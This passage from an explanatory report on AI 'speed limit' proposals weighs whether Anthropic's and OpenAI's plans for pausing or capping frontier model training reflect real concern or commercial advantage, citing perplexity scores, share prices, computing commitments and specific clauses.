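A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter scores 4, and improving to one half lowers the score to 2. A single number would suit a treaty, but the score depends on the text and on how each laboratory divides it into tokens. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and do not reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published scores on internal code, which outsiders cannot check.

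#### Concern and advantage

Anthropic's timing invites suspicion. Its shares began trading on 19 November and rose about 8 percent on the morning the essay came out, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, as a risk to investors. Nobody outside the company had seen the original schedule, and Anthropic kept releasing commercial products all autumn. The post concedes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, which makes the price rise harder to interpret. It also concedes that a false prospectus would be a legal risk, so some training run probably was delayed.

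Waiting can also cost a company money, so one with large computing commitments has reason to keep any pause short. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over ten years and can cancel only about a fifth of it, according to *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams. Spread evenly, six weeks of that spending comes to about $6 billion. Anthropic did not lose this sum, because the chips can serve customers during a pause.

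The proposal's individual clauses are better evidence of motive than its timing, and some are odd requests for a company that only wants to protect its position. The authority Amodei proposes could block Anthropic's own training, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm even when they obey the rules. A waiting period for frontier models would burden the leading company most, and Anthropic was leading in November. With a 75-day wait, a company that produced a new generation every six months might, at worst, need eight and a half months, which would give competitors time to catch up.

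Other clauses are more convenient for the companies. Amodei also supports tighter limits on chips for China, which would hold back Anthropic's competitors there. China's *Global Times* called his September essay an attempt to preserve American dominance through "regulatory monopolies" (Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). OpenAI accepted a commercial cost when it paused training in September and when it published its perplexity scores. But its proposal leaves the companies to agree on the limits and uses OpenAI's own measure.

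Lee, in *Why the U.S. and China can’t hit the brakes on AI*, suspects that real concern and the wish to protect a market position are intertwined, which fits this evidence better than either motive alone. Legislators can adopt a useful clause without settling the question of motive. Clauses that burden only the proposer's rivals deserve the most scrutiny, and it makes sense to ask who would check compliance with the rest. In Anthropic's case, METR's staff could do some of that checking as early as January by reporting whether training had begun and what had improved by then.
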